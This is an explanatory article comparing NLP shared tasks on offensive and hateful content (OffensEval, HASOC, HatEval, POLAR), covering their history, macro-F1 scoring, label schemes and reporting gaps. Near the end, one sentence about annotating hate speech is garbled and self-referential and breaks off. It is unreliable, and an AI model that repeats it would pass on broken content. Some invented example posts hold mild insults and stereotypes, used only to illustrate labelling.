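# Shared tasks in natural-language processing: HASOC, SemEval and OffensEval compared

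## What a shared task is, and how SemEval, OffensEval and HASOC are related

A shared task is an open competition in which teams build systems for one defined problem and the organisers score every system on the same test data with the same measure. Researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have used shared tasks for problems such as machine translation, speech recognition and the analysis of sentence structure. Since the late 2010s they have also used them to detect hateful and offensive posts on social media. Two well-known examples are OffensEval, which ran at the SemEval workshop in 2019 and 2020, and HASOC, which began in 2019.

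Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, define shared tasks as "community-organised challenges or competitions" to which teams of researchers submit systems. They note that other research areas speak of challenges, benchmarks or evaluation campaigns. They counted 67 shared tasks at three large NLP conferences in 2020. No body regulates the format, and Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sharing Is Caring* that its conventions developed without a consistent framework. Two shared tasks can therefore differ a good deal in what they require of a team.

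Typically, the organisers collect thousands of texts and pay or persuade people to label them. They publish most of the labelled texts, and the teams spend weeks or months building systems on them. Then the organisers release further texts without labels. Each team applies its system to these on its own machines and sends back a prediction for every text. Such a set of predictions is usually called a run. Hanbury, Müller and colleagues explain the term in *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2018), their survey of evaluation methods. The organisers compare each run with the labels they have kept back, publish a ranking and write an overview paper. The teams write system description papers explaining what they built. The cycle is slow. For the 2027 workshop, SemEval's chairs scheduled training data for September 2026, three weeks of evaluation in January and the meeting for the summer.

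Nissim and colleagues see advancing research as the purpose of shared tasks and competition as a way to get people to take part. Competition can conflict with that purpose, because a team that wants to win has reasons to keep its best techniques to itself or to tune its system to the quirks of one dataset. Neither teaches other researchers much about the problem.

### Benchmarks, Kaggle contests and company tests

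A static benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule that anyone may use at any time. It can contain the same texts as a shared task, but it differs in timing and in who does the scoring. Teams in a shared task face a deadline and do not know the answers when they submit. Researchers who use a benchmark can often download the answers with the texts, score their own systems as many times as they like and report the best result. Most shared tasks become benchmarks once they are over, and SemEval's chairs require organisers to keep the data available for later work. A score from the competition therefore deserves more trust than an equal score reported three years later.

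Kaggle is a commercial platform for prediction contests. Hanbury and colleagues describe how companies began to post their own problems on such platforms and offer prize money for solutions. One Kaggle contest, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, dealt with abuse in Wikipedia comments, and researchers later reused its data as extra training material for a shared task on aggression. Kaggle contests and shared tasks work in nearly the same way and differ mainly in what they are meant to produce. A company that pays for a contest wants a working predictor, whereas a shared task is supposed to produce a public dataset and a set of papers. *UniAgent at INLG 2027*, a proposal by the Webis research group for a future shared task, even places the "epistemological foundation" of the format in those papers rather than in the runs. However, fewer than half of the 115 teams that submitted results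 to OffensEval in 2019 published a paper. A shared task can also be run through Kaggle, as HASOC's organisers showed when they used it to collect their 2025 runs.

An internal company test differs more from a shared task. A firm that moderates a platform can test its filter on last night's posts, with labels from its own moderators under its own rules. It chooses the measure, no rival enters, and it need not publish anything. Such a test may well predict the filter's performance next week better than any public ranking. Hanbury and colleagues remark that companies with real-time systems often take little interest in results on static historical data, which are too far from their operating needs. However, outsiders can neither check the firm's result nor compare it with another firm's. Some evaluations combine the two approaches. In NewsREEL, an evaluation campaign on news recommendation,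 a commercial provider let academic teams run their algorithms in its live service and measured how they did with real readers.

### From message understanding to SemEval and FIRE

The common test collection goes back to experiments on library search at Cranfield in England in the 1960s. The experiments established the basic method: a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of queries, and human judgements of which documents answer which query. They did not include a regular contest among outside groups.

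In 1987 a US Navy laboratory held the first Message Understanding Conference, and the defence research agency DARPA supported the series that followed. The participating systems had to extract facts from military messages and, later, from news reports. The first meeting had no common scoring. Later meetings gave every group the same form to fill in (for an attack, say, the perpetrator, the target and the weapon) and scored the entries by precision and recall, two measures from library search. The series adopted the F-score, which combines the two, in 1992. In the same year the US standards agency NIST launched the Text Retrieval Conference, TREC, which applied the Cranfield method to collections of hundreds of thousands of documents. Nobody could judge so many documents by hand, so NIST's assessors read only those that the competing systems had ranked near the top, which meant that the competitors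 helped to build the test collection. TREC also divided its programme into "tracks", a term that other forums adopted.

Senseval, first held in 1998, extended the method to word sense disambiguation, which means deciding, for example, whether "bank" in a sentence means a financial institution or the side of a river. The right answer depends on how people read the sentence, so the organisers had to show that careful readers would agree on it. From 1999 the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) ran its own shared task each year. Its organisers gave all teams the same training file as well as the same test file, which suited the machine-learning methods then spreading through the field.

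Herbelot, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Proceedings of the fourteenth workshop on semantic evaluation*, trace how Senseval became SemEval. The Senseval meetings of 1998, 2001 and 2004 dealt only with word senses. In 2007 the organisers changed the name and expanded the programme to other questions of meaning, and the workshop has met every year since 2012. A separate series of shared tasks began in India in 2008 at the Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation (FIRE), modelled on TREC and its European and Japanese counterparts, CLEF and NTCIR. FIRE added the languages of the Indian subcontinent, for which few test collections existed.

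### A workshop, a task and a track

The names SemEval, OffensEval and HASOC refer to different kinds of things. SemEval is a series of research workshops, each with its own collection of shared tasks, according to its *International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation* page. Most of these tasks have nothing to do with abuse. The 2026 list, for example, includes generating humour, judging the similarity of stories and detecting politicians' evasive answers. A system's score therefore applies to a particular task at a particular SemEval workshop, not to SemEval as a whole.

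OffensEval is one of SemEval's tasks. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues ran the first edition on English tweets (*SemEval-2019 Task 6*, 2019) and ranked systems separately on three sub-tasks. Systems had to decide whether a tweet was offensive (sub-task A), whether an offensive tweet was aimed at anyone (sub-task B), and whether the target was an individual, a group or something else (sub-task C). The best scores were 0.829, 0.755 and 0.660 respectively, so "the OffensEval 2019 score" is ambiguous unless the sub-task is named. A second edition in 2020 added Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish to English. SemEval has also hosted related tasks under other names, including HatEval, on hate speech against immigrants and women, which ran alongside OffensEval in 2019.

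HASOC (Hate Speech and Offensive Content Identification) is a track at FIRE, the Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation, much as OffensEval is a task at SemEval. FIRE had twelve tracks in 2025, according to Mandl, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) in *Report on the 17th Meeting of Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation (FIRE)*. HASOC's stated purpose is narrower than OffensEval's. Mandl, Modha and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the HASOC Track at FIRE 2020*, present it as a way to create test collections for languages with few resources, with English included for comparison. HASOC has also lasted longer than OffensEval. Its 2024 edition was the sixth, according to that year's call for participation, and in 2025 the track moved from posts to memes (images with short text) in Bangla, Hindi, Gujarati and Bodo (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the HASOC Track at FIRE 2025*).

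The host's rules influence how long a competition lasts and how much it changes. In their call for 2027, SemEval's chairs prefer new tasks to reruns when all else is equal, and they ask proposers to justify a rerun with a new kind of evaluation, new genres or a much larger scale. FIRE also selects its tracks afresh each year. *FIRE 2026* (Dave, 2026), the call for that year's tracks, gave preference to tasks that bring in a new paradigm or a substantial amount of new data. Both sets of rules give organisers good reason to change a task between editions, which is good for research but makes it harder to track one score over time.

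The competitions have some organisers and participants in common, though they do not share a dataset or a ranking. Marcos Zampieri led OffensEval in 2019 and was one of the organisers of HASOC 2024, the edition described in *Overview of the HASOC Track at FIRE 2024* by Raihan, Ghosh and colleagues. He and Shervin Malmasi, another OffensEval organiser, are now SemEval chairs. Sandip Modha, a long-standing HASOC organiser, competed in OffensEval 2019 with a team that came 22nd in sub-task A.

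### Training data, gold labels and baselines

In a shared task, systems learn from a training set of labelled texts. Teams use a development set, also labelled, to choose among variants of their system before the final test. Teams are ranked on the test set, whose labels stay hidden until the competition ends. OLID, the dataset of OffensEval 2019, had 13,240 tweets for training and 860 for testing, plus 320 trial tweets released before the start. It had no separate development set, so a team that wanted a sizable one had to set aside some of the training tweets.

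Gold labels are the labels that the organisers treat as correct. For offensiveness, they record only what a few people thought, so they are less authoritative than the name suggests. For OLID, Zampieri and colleagues hired experienced crowdworkers and dropped those who did badly on test questions. Two workers labelled each tweet. If they disagreed, a third labelled it and the majority label became the gold label. The scoring counts an error whenever a system's label differs from the gold label, even if one of the annotators chose the same label as the system.

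How often annotators agree is therefore the first thing to ask about a dataset. The raw percentage is misleading, because people who label at random will agree some of the time. Suppose that two annotators each mark 28 per cent of tweets as offensive without reading them. They will both say "offensive" on about 8 per cent of the tweets and both say "not offensive" on about 52 per cent, which makes 60 per cent agreement out of nothing. Measures of inter-annotator agreement such as Cohen's kappa correct for this:

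kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two annotators do read the tweets and agree on 80 per cent of them, with the same label proportions, kappa is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.50, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. SemEval's chairs make agreement a criterion for accepting a task, but they set no minimum.

A baseline is a simple system, or a constant answer, whose score is compared with those of the entries. SemEval's chairs advise organisers to supply a reasonable one, such as a current language model, in addition to random guessing or always choosing the most common label. This is sound advice, because a weak baseline makes every entry look good. Zampieri and colleagues included several baselines in OffensEval 2019. For sub-task A, a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, scored 0.69, and a convolutional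 neural network scored 0.80. Only nine of the 104 teams beat the neural network.

### Precision, recall and macro-averaged F1

All these scores are macro-averaged F1. The calculation starts with three counts for one class, such as "offensive". True positives (TP) are offensive tweets that the system flags as offensive, false positives (FP) are harmless tweets that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are offensive tweets that it misses.

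precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive tweets that the system finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a system with very low precision gets a low F1 even if its recall is perfect.

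The macro average repeats the calculation with each class in turn as the one to be found, and takes the plain mean of the results. With two classes:

macro F1 = (F1 for "offensive" + F1 for "not offensive") / 2

Zampieri and colleagues chose this measure because their classes were so uneven in size. The test set for sub-task A had 240 offensive tweets and 620 inoffensive ones. A program that labels every tweet "not offensive" has 620 true positives, 240 false positives and no false negatives for that class, so its F1 is 1,240 / 1,480, or 0.84. It has no true positives for the offensive class, so its F1 there is 0, and the mean of the two scores is 0.42. A program that labels every tweet "offensive" gets 480 / 1,100, or 0.44, for the offensive class and 0 for the other, a mean of 0.22.

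The first program's accuracy, or share of correct answers, is 72 per cent (620 of 860 tweets), which sounds like a respectable start for a hard problem. But it found none of the offensive tweets it was meant to find. Macro F1 reflects this failure because the 240 offensive tweets determine half of the score, although they make up little more than a quarter of the test set.

The table compares the two constant answers with a program that flags 28 per cent of the tweets at random and with an invented but plausible system. The invented system finds 160 of the 240 offensive tweets and wrongly flags 60 harmless ones.

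| Method | Accuracy | F1, offensive | F1, not offensive | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not offensive" | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Always "offensive" | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Random flags on 28 per cent | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Invented system | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Random flagging scores higher on macro F1 than either constant answer, so the realistic baseline for this test set is about 0.50, not 0.42. Eight of the 104 teams scored below it. The scores for constant answers also depend on the class proportions, so a macro F1 figure is hard to interpret without knowing them. On a test set with equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive tweets, either constant answer would score 0.33.

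The hypothetical system would have ranked just outside the top ten in 2019. It misses one in three offensive tweets, and more than a quarter of the tweets it flags are not offensive. It might be good enough to sort posts into a queue for human moderators, but it would cause a lot of complaints if it deleted posts automatically.

Shared tasks can also calculate macro F1 differently. OffensEval's sub-task A averages the F1 scores for two classes of one label. For the memes of HASOC 2025, Ghosh and colleagues describe macro F1 as the mean of the F1 scores for four separate labels: sentiment, sarcasm, vulgarity and abuse. Their best result for Hindi, 0.657, therefore partly measures how well sarcasm was recognised.

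## How organisers make results comparable

A macro F1 of 0.80 is hard to interpret without other scores obtained on the same texts under the same rules. Most of an organiser's work is creating those conditions. From proposal to final meeting, a shared task takes about eight months at FIRE and more than a year at SemEval.

### From proposal to published data

SemEval and FIRE run much the same cycle under different rules. The table is based on SemEval's 2027 call and standing rules, the FIRE 2026 call that Dave circulated, and HASOC's recent practice.

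| Step | SemEval | FIRE and HASOC |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a task | Independent experts review a three-page proposal | Organisers send a proposal to the three track coordinators |
| Time from training data to test data | About four months | About one month |
| Test phase | Up to three weeks | About two weeks |
| Platform | CodaLab or a similar site | Mostly Codabench or Kaggle; HASOC has also used CodaLab and a site of its own |
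| Peer review of team papers | Participants review one another's papers | Each track's own committee provides at least two reviews |
| Publication | ACL Anthology, the field's free online archive | Working notes at CEUR, a free online series; overviews also in the ACM digital library |
| Data afterwards | Zenodo or another permanent public archive | Information Retrieval Society of India, for users who sign a form |

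SemEval's reviewers may know nothing of its recent tasks, so a proposal has to be clear without that background. The chairs reject outright any proposal with a single organiser, and they strongly encourage a pilot study to find problems before they delay the task. Thomas Mandl, one of FIRE's three coordinators for 2026, has helped to organise HASOC since it began. SemEval's chairs similarly include two OffensEval organisers, but outside experts review their colleagues' proposals. Dave's call does not mention outside reviewers.

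Once the host accepts a task, its organisers prepare the data. SemEval expects them to clear the licences, because a public post still belongs to its author. The organisers release the training data with a format checker for submissions, the official scoring program, and the code of a baseline system, so a newcomer can quickly make a valid entry.

Some FIRE schedules are tighter than they appear in the table. For HASOC's meme task, Ghosh's *1st CFP* (2025) scheduled the Bangla training data for 24 May and the test set for 15 June, three weeks later. According to FIRE's *varta 2026* (2026), another FIRE track allowed ten days between the test data and the deadline for runs. Short schedules favour teams that already have a system from an earlier edition.

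In the test phase, the platform scores each run automatically. POLAR, SemEval's 2026 task on polarised posts, had typical rules. Its *How to Participate* allowed each team up to 999 submissions during development, with results visible only to that team, and then three attempts on the test set, of which the last counted. SemEval closed registration on 24 January, the day before the test phase began. The cap on test attempts keeps teams from tuning to the test set. It has varied from two in SemEval's *CodaLab Frequently Asked Questions* for 2017 to as many as ten in SemEval's advice to organisers a year later.

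After the ranking, teams write papers about their systems. SemEval's *Paper Submission Requirements* tell them to give enough detail for others to rebuild the system, and to spend more words on analysis than on rank. Teams should include ablation experiments, in which they remove one component at a time and measure how much the score falls. SemEval's best paper award need not go to the highest-scoring team.

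Shared tasks deliberately review papers more lightly than conferences do. The organisers of one SemEval task in 2021 promised to accept every paper that described its system clearly and adequately, and they invited reports of ideas that had not worked. Universal Dependencies' *System description papers*, the instructions for a CoNLL task in 2018, also describes review as a check on basic requirements. This policy gets failed ideas published, but reviewers do not press authors hard on their explanations. SemEval's reviewers are rival teams, who can see the authors' names. At HASOC in 2025, six of the seven reviewers listed in FIRE's *Preface* also coordinated the track, which gave them close knowledge of the data but little independence from it.

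Finally, organisers archive the data. FIRE lets organisers who may not redistribute tweets publish the tweet IDs instead, which other researchers can use to download the texts. Fewer of the tweets remain available each year because users delete them or close their accounts, so a researcher who rebuilds the collection later may test on fewer texts than the original teams did.

### What is constant and what varies

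Organisers score all the teams in a sub-task on the same test items, with the same gold labels, measure and deadline. Readers can therefore conclude only that one system's answers matched the labels better than another's on those texts, though the gap may be too small to matter.

Teams differ in most of what they do before the upload. In OffensEval 2019, several teams trained on outside datasets as well as on OLID. One of them, NLPR@SRPOL, used various public datasets and another that linguists had labelled for the team. Zampieri and colleagues list NLPR@SRPOL among the three best teams by average rank. For the next edition, Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, supplied more than nine million English tweets labelled mostly by machine. Of the 87 teams in the English competition, 58 used these tweets, six tried them without benefit, and the rest used only the tweets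 that people had labelled. Some teams also added data from HASOC 2019 or Kaggle, and one made its own dataset.

Teams also differ in computing power. Nissim and colleagues cite a 2013 machine-translation contest in which the winners raised their score by about 0.8 per cent with the help of a terabyte of working memory that the other teams probably lacked. They also compared the ranks of academic and company teams in about 100 shared tasks from 2014 to 2016, on a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last. Teams without a company member averaged 0.52, and teams made up entirely of company staff averaged 0.23. Better resources are the obvious explanation, but some of the gap may arise because companies that expect to do badly withdraw to protect their reputations.

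Organisers used to deal with unequal data by running a "closed" track, in which teams could train only on the official data, alongside an "open" one. Nissim and colleagues found that closed tracks were dying out, and did not regret it. Most good systems already relied on pretrained components built from large amounts of outside text, so a closed track had to either exclude the best methods or let in outside data. The problem has grown since, because a typical entry now starts from a complete pretrained language model, and two teams with identical training files can start from models of very different size and quality.

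In 2006, the computer scientist Hal Daumé wrote on his blog, nlpers, that almost every team in a shared task uses its own learning algorithm and its own features, the properties of the text given to the algorithm as input. When a team does well, it is therefore hard to tell whether the algorithm or the features were responsible. Daumé suggested that organisers might fix one and let the teams vary the other. A reader objected that this would exclude good ideas, because some ways of representing a problem work only with certain algorithms. The reader preferred to leave the contest unrestricted and run controlled studies afterwards. Daumé's proposal would be difficult to apply today because neural networks learn their own features.

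A ranking therefore compares whole systems, including the data, machines and working hours behind them. Evidence about a method has to come from experiments in which one team changes one thing. For example, HASOC's organisers report in *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* (Mandl, Modha and colleagues, 2021) that the winning team in Marathi tried to improve its model with labelled English tweets from OffensEval 2019 and Hindi ones from HASOC 2019. The Hindi tweets helped more, which is plausible because Hindi and Marathi are closely related. This comparison is evidence about method, although it comes from one model and one small dataset. The same team's lead of 0.034 over the runner-up is much harder to interpret, because the runner-up used a different pretrained model and also had Hindi data.

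### How participation thins out

Only a minority of the teams that sign up for a large shared task appear in its ranking, and even fewer describe their methods.

| Competition | Sign-ups | Teams with results | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2019 | about 800 | 115 (14% of sign-ups) | 50 (43% of teams with results) |
| OffensEval 2020 | 528 | 145 (27%) | 70 (48%) |
| HASOC 2021 | 102 | 65 (64%) | 47 (72%) |

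*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025) reports that its emotion-detection task drew over 700 participants, final submissions from more than 200 teams and 93 papers.

The drop from registration to submission exaggerates how many teams gave up, because registration is free and often the only way to see the data. HASOC, for instance, password-protected its 2024 files and sent the passwords to anyone who registered. Many of the roughly 685 teams that registered for OffensEval 2019 but submitted nothing may never have built a system. HASOC kept a far larger share of its teams, perhaps because a smaller forum attracts fewer teams that only want to see the data.

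Some teams start work on a shared task and then give up. In a 2017 survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, respondents who had withdrawn mentioned poor documentation, data that were hard to obtain, earlier results that they could not reproduce, and more work than they had expected. However, only five respondents had withdrawn, against 133 who had taken part in a shared task, and people who lose interest in shared tasks are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about them.

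The second drop, from results to papers, does more damage to the record. In the sample that Nissim and colleagues examined, which consisted mostly of small tasks with around ten teams, only about 9 per cent of teams failed to publish a description. In OffensEval 2019 the figure was 57 per cent. A popular task seems to attract many people who will run a model but will not write a paper about it. Their scores stay in the table, but readers cannot learn how the systems produced them. When Zampieri and colleagues charted the kinds of model used in sub-task A, they had to include a category for systems without a description.

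The missing teams probably had weaker results on average, since a team whose system does badly in development has less reason to submit, and a team that ranks poorly has less reason to write a paper. The average published score is therefore likely to be higher than the average for all teams that tried, and the published papers are likely to over-represent methods that worked.

### How the paper requirement shapes the record

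Missing papers can distort even the account of who won, as happened with HASOC 2021. Mandl and colleagues print rankings of all the teams but discuss only those that submitted a paper. In three of the five competitions, the first-placed team had not submitted one, and the text describes the second-placed team as first or its submission as the best.

| Competition | First in the ranking | Described as best in the text |
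|---|---|---|
| English, sub-task A | NLP-CIC, 0.8305 | HUNLP, 0.8215 |
| English, sub-task B | NLP-CIC, 0.6657 | neuro-utmn-thales, 0.6577 |
| Hindi, sub-task A | t1, 0.7825 | Super Mario, 0.7797 |

The discrepancy is larger for Hindi, where the text's "second team", NeuralSpace, ranked fifth. For English, the abstract gives the best result as 0.83, which is NLP-CIC's score, while the text presents HUNLP's graph-based neural network as the winning method. A reader who combines the two will conclude that this network reached 0.83, when it reached 0.82. The overview does not explain how NLP-CIC got its score. The error about the method is more serious than the small difference in scores, because surveys and later papers tend to repeat an overview's description of the winner.

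Organisers have tried several ways to get more teams to write papers. SemEval's *Frequently Asked Questions* encourage every team to write one but do not require it, adding that even a low-scoring system may offer insights. To appear in POLAR's official ranking, teams had to submit a paper. Birzeit University's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* for a 2025 shared task went further, treating registration for the dataset as a binding promise to submit a paper.

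Each rule has a drawback. POLAR's condition would have made the text and tables of HASOC 2021 agree, but only by removing NLP-CIC's higher scores from the ranking. OffensEval 2019 would have lost 65 of its 115 teams unless the rule had persuaded some of them to write papers. A binding promise at registration could deter beginners, who do not yet know whether they will have anything to report. The simplest improvement would be to keep all the scores, mark the ones without a paper, and state in the text when the top system has no paper.

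### The case for shared tasks

Daumé thought shared tasks were justified mainly because they could teach researchers what works, but that they delivered this benefit least reliably. The other benefits he listed were easier to obtain. A shared task draws attention to a problem, gets people to discuss the same thing, leaves a benchmark behind, and spares newcomers the work of collecting data and writing a scoring program.

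SemEval charges nothing to take part or to publish, though attending the workshop costs money. FIRE tries to provide organisers with undergraduate volunteers who help build the collections, so students can also learn about research by making a dataset.

New languages are perhaps the best argument for shared tasks. When OffensEval expanded beyond English in 2020, 58 of the 145 teams with results entered no English competition, so they would have had no place in the English-only 2019 edition. Mandl and colleagues count nine Indian languages in FIRE's 2025 tracks, including Tulu and Bodo, which commercial developers have little incentive to serve. The datasets also remain useful after the contests end. The Marathi team, for example, used tweets from both OffensEval and HASOC.

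There is also some evidence, from another field, that shared tasks have practical benefits, although few are known to have improved a system in daily use. The US National Library of Medicine entered its software for indexing medical articles in a shared task called BioASQ, then adopted some of the other teams' techniques. Hanbury and colleagues quote the library's estimate that this improved the accuracy of the software's suggestions by 4.5 per cent.

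### Secrecy, conflicts of interest and narrow research

Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*, raised concerns about competition in shared tasks and called for a common framework. A team may describe its system too vaguely for other researchers to rebuild it, either deliberately, to protect an advantage in the next edition, or unintentionally, because it modelled its paper on earlier vague ones.

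Reports of what didn't work are especially useful to other teams. If ten teams try the same unhelpful method and none mentions it, an eleventh may try it the next year. Nissim and colleagues regard leaving out such failures as a missed opportunity, since shared tasks are among the few places where a negative result does not count against a paper. Jochen Leidner, one of Daumé's readers, complained that people who see a shared task as a contest add improvised fixes to gain a few places, and that nobody learns much from the result.

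Organisers who enter their own competition have a conflict of interest, since they see the test data before anyone else. Nissim and colleagues found organisers competing in 5.8 per cent of the tasks they reviewed, usually small ones. These teams did well, with an average rank of 0.08 on a scale where 0 is first place. Nissim and colleagues suggest that the small number of competitors could explain this. That explanation is weak, because a team placed at random would average 0.5 however many teams competed. The organisers' long familiarity with the problem and the data seems a likelier explanation, and it need not involve cheating. Nissim and colleagues recommend letting organisers compete as long as both the overview and the system paper disclose it. Readers can then discount the result if they wish.

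Shared tasks may also narrow research. Daumé worried that they draw too much attention to one problem and that standard data can rule out good methods. In machine translation, for example, a way of splitting text into words that suits one type of system may handicap another. In abuse detection, Zampieri and colleagues observed in 2020 that several other competitions, including HASOC, had adopted label hierarchies similar to OffensEval's. This similarity helps researchers combine datasets, but a form of abuse that fits none of the labels will get less attention, however common it is.

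It is uncertain how widespread these problems are. The survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues received 175 responses, 167 of them from people who knew what a shared task was. Of those who had taken part in one, 80 per cent had done so at least twice. The respondents were volunteers recruited through mailing lists and social media. Parra Escartín and colleagues defend the results as valid because they received more than five times the recommended minimum of 30 responses, but a larger sample does not correct for self-selection. The survey is therefore a good source for the kinds of trouble people have met, but not for how often they meet it.

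### Checklists, public tracks and software submission

Parra Escartín and colleagues responded with a checklist meant to make organisers think about transparency and ethics before a task begins, and to show future participants what to expect. They kept it voluntary and flexible because shared tasks differ so much, but this means careless organisers can ignore it. Hosts, by contrast, can enforce requirements. SemEval's chairs can refuse a proposal that does not state the licence for its data, and FIRE bars a team of organisers from offering a track the following year if none of them attends the meeting.

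Nissim and colleagues proposed splitting the competition into two tracks. The main one would be a "public track", where teams could use any data, code or pretrained model that they then make freely available to everyone. Teams unwilling to share would compete in a separate "proprietary track". They admit that this would not make the current edition fair, but everybody could start the next one with the winners' tools. They also wanted each team to fill in a form reporting what did not work. When fairness and progress conflict, they choose progress. The plan would be awkward for the many researchers who now use commercial language models, since they can pay to query such a model but cannot give it away.

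Organisers can also collect the teams' software instead of their predictions. CoNLL did this for its 2015 shared task through TIRA, a web platform for running competitions, which Hanbury and colleagues describe. Each team installs its system on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the platform hosts, and can test it there on the training data. For the final test, TIRA copies the machine into a sealed environment without internet access and runs the software on the hidden texts. It then saves the output for scoring and deletes the copy. The team never sees the test texts, so it cannot label them by hand or adjust its system to them.

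Sixteen teams submitted software to CoNLL in 2015, and Hanbury and colleagues conclude that participation did not fall despite the extra work. That was one edition of a well-established task with experienced participants, and a competition full of beginners might lose more teams. PAN, a series of tasks on questions such as who wrote a text, has used TIRA since 2012 and had gathered more than 150 programs by the time of Hanbury and colleagues' survey. Most organisers still prefer files of predictions because they are much easier to handle.

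Software submission solves only part of the problem. As Nissim and colleagues point out, a program may run without others being allowed to inspect or reuse it. Teams can still train their systems with unequal resources, and a system run without internet access cannot use a commercial model hosted elsewhere. The great advantage of software submission is that old systems remain available for new tests. The OffensEval teams of 2019 submitted predictions for 860 tweets. If they had submitted working software instead, the organisers could have run it on the 2020 tweets and seen how much of any rise in scores came from better systems.

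## What counts as offensive or hateful in each task

OffensEval, HASOC, HatEval and POLAR all deal with hostile posts, but their labels often mean different things, so a post that is a clear positive in one can be a clear negative in another. Testing a 2019 system on 2020 tweets is fair only if the labels mean the same thing in both years.

### Four label schemes

The three levels of labels in OLID correspond to OffensEval's three sub-tasks. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) defines a post as offensive at level A if it contains "any form of non-acceptable language (profanity) or a targeted offense", whether veiled or direct, so a single swear word is enough. At level B, untargeted posts contain general profanity. At level C, targets that are neither individuals nor groups include organisations, events and issues. Of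 OLID's 4,640 offensive tweets, 2,507 target an individual, 1,152 a group and 430 something else, while 551 have no target. OLID has no label for hate speech. Zampieri and colleagues note that many insults against groups would commonly count as hate speech, but their group label also covers insults to people of one political affiliation.

HASOC's organisers begin with a similar binary choice. In 2021 the positive class, HOF, took in hateful, offensive and profane posts, and NOT took in the rest. Mandl and colleagues then divided HOF into three classes:

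- Hate speech ascribes negative attributes to people because they belong to a group, for example by race, political opinion, gender, sexual orientation, social status or health.
- Offence degrades, dehumanises or insults an individual.
- Profanity is swearing or cursing without insult or abuse.

HASOC also has an exception, which OLID lacks, for language that is normal for its speakers, such as young people, and offends nobody. Annotators should leave such posts in the NOT class.

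HatEval's definition is much narrower. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, counted a tweet as hateful only if it attacked women or immigrants. Stappen, Brunn and Schuller (2020), in *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection*, reprint a HatEval tweet that directs crude insults at a man and is labelled "not hateful". For hateful tweets, HatEval's annotators also recorded whether the target was an individual or a group, and whether the tweet's author was aggressive.

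POLAR deals with hostility between groups. In *POLAR*, Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2025) told annotators to mark a text as polarised if it clearly showed, for instance, a negative attitude to an out-group or blind support for an in-group. Swearing alone does not make a text polarised. Annotators then chose one or more types of polarisation: political, racial or ethnic, religious, gender or sexual, and other. In 18 of the 22 languages, they also marked how the text expressed the polarisation: stereotyping, vilification, dehumanisation, extreme language, lack of empathy, or invalidation (denying a group's identity or existence).

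### The same post under each scheme

The table applies the published definitions to five invented posts. Where a definition leaves the answer open, the cell gives the condition.

| Post | OLID | HASOC | HatEval | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Missed the damn bus again." | Offensive, untargeted | Profane, unless the annotator finds the language normal | Not hateful | Not polarised |
| "Kevin, you are an idiot." | Offensive, targeted, individual | Offensive | Not hateful | Not polarised |
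| "Immigrants never bother to learn the language." | Offensive, targeted, group, if the annotator sees a veiled insult | Hate speech | Hateful, group, not aggressive | Polarised: racial or ethnic; stereotype, extreme language |
| "He called my brother 'a moron', so I blocked him." | Open: no rule for quotations | Open: no rule for quotations | Not hateful | Not polarised |
| "Men are useless, the lot of them." | Offensive, targeted, group | Hate speech | Not hateful | Polarised: gender or sexual; stereotype |

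None of the five posts gets the same answer in every task. A filter that reproduced OLID's labels perfectly would mislabel at least three of them in HatEval, and such differences are one reason systems do worse on data from tasks they weren't trained on. The insult to Kevin might get a different label if he were a woman. One of HatEval's examples of hate is a Spanish tweet that swears at an Argentine politician, tells her to shut up and calls her trash. The task's general definition of hate speech requires an attack based on a characteristic such as gender, and it is debatable whether this tweet meets it.

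A broad definition of offence also affects what a good score means. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, argue that OLID's definition emphasises vocabulary and the reader's reaction, whereas "abusive" implies an intention to hurt. They cite a tweet from OLID's offensive class whose author admires a woman's looks, using "damn" and an abbreviated swear word. They checked the offensive tweets by hand and found a profanity or slur in 2,901 of the 4,400 in the training set and 154 of the 240 in the test set, roughly two-thirds of each. A program that looked for any of 861 offensive words scored a macro F1 of 0.722 on the test set, better than the organisers' support vector machine at 0.690, though well behind the winning system at 0.829. Much of what OffensEval measured in 2019 was therefore the recognition of rude words, and a single score does not show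 how well a system handles the other third of the offensive tweets, which contain none and are harder to detect.

### Definitions, guidelines and judgement

Annotators can disagree for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different response.

They may be working with different definitions. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive language. In 71 cases the creators had adopted an earlier definition, in 41 they had written their own, and in 23 they reported none. Without a definition, annotators have to supply one. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), a paper on *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020)

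One study of online comments from Malta recommends leaving the label "hate speech" out of annotation schemes because annotators have different thresholds for it. It proposes asking them a series of narrower questions instead.

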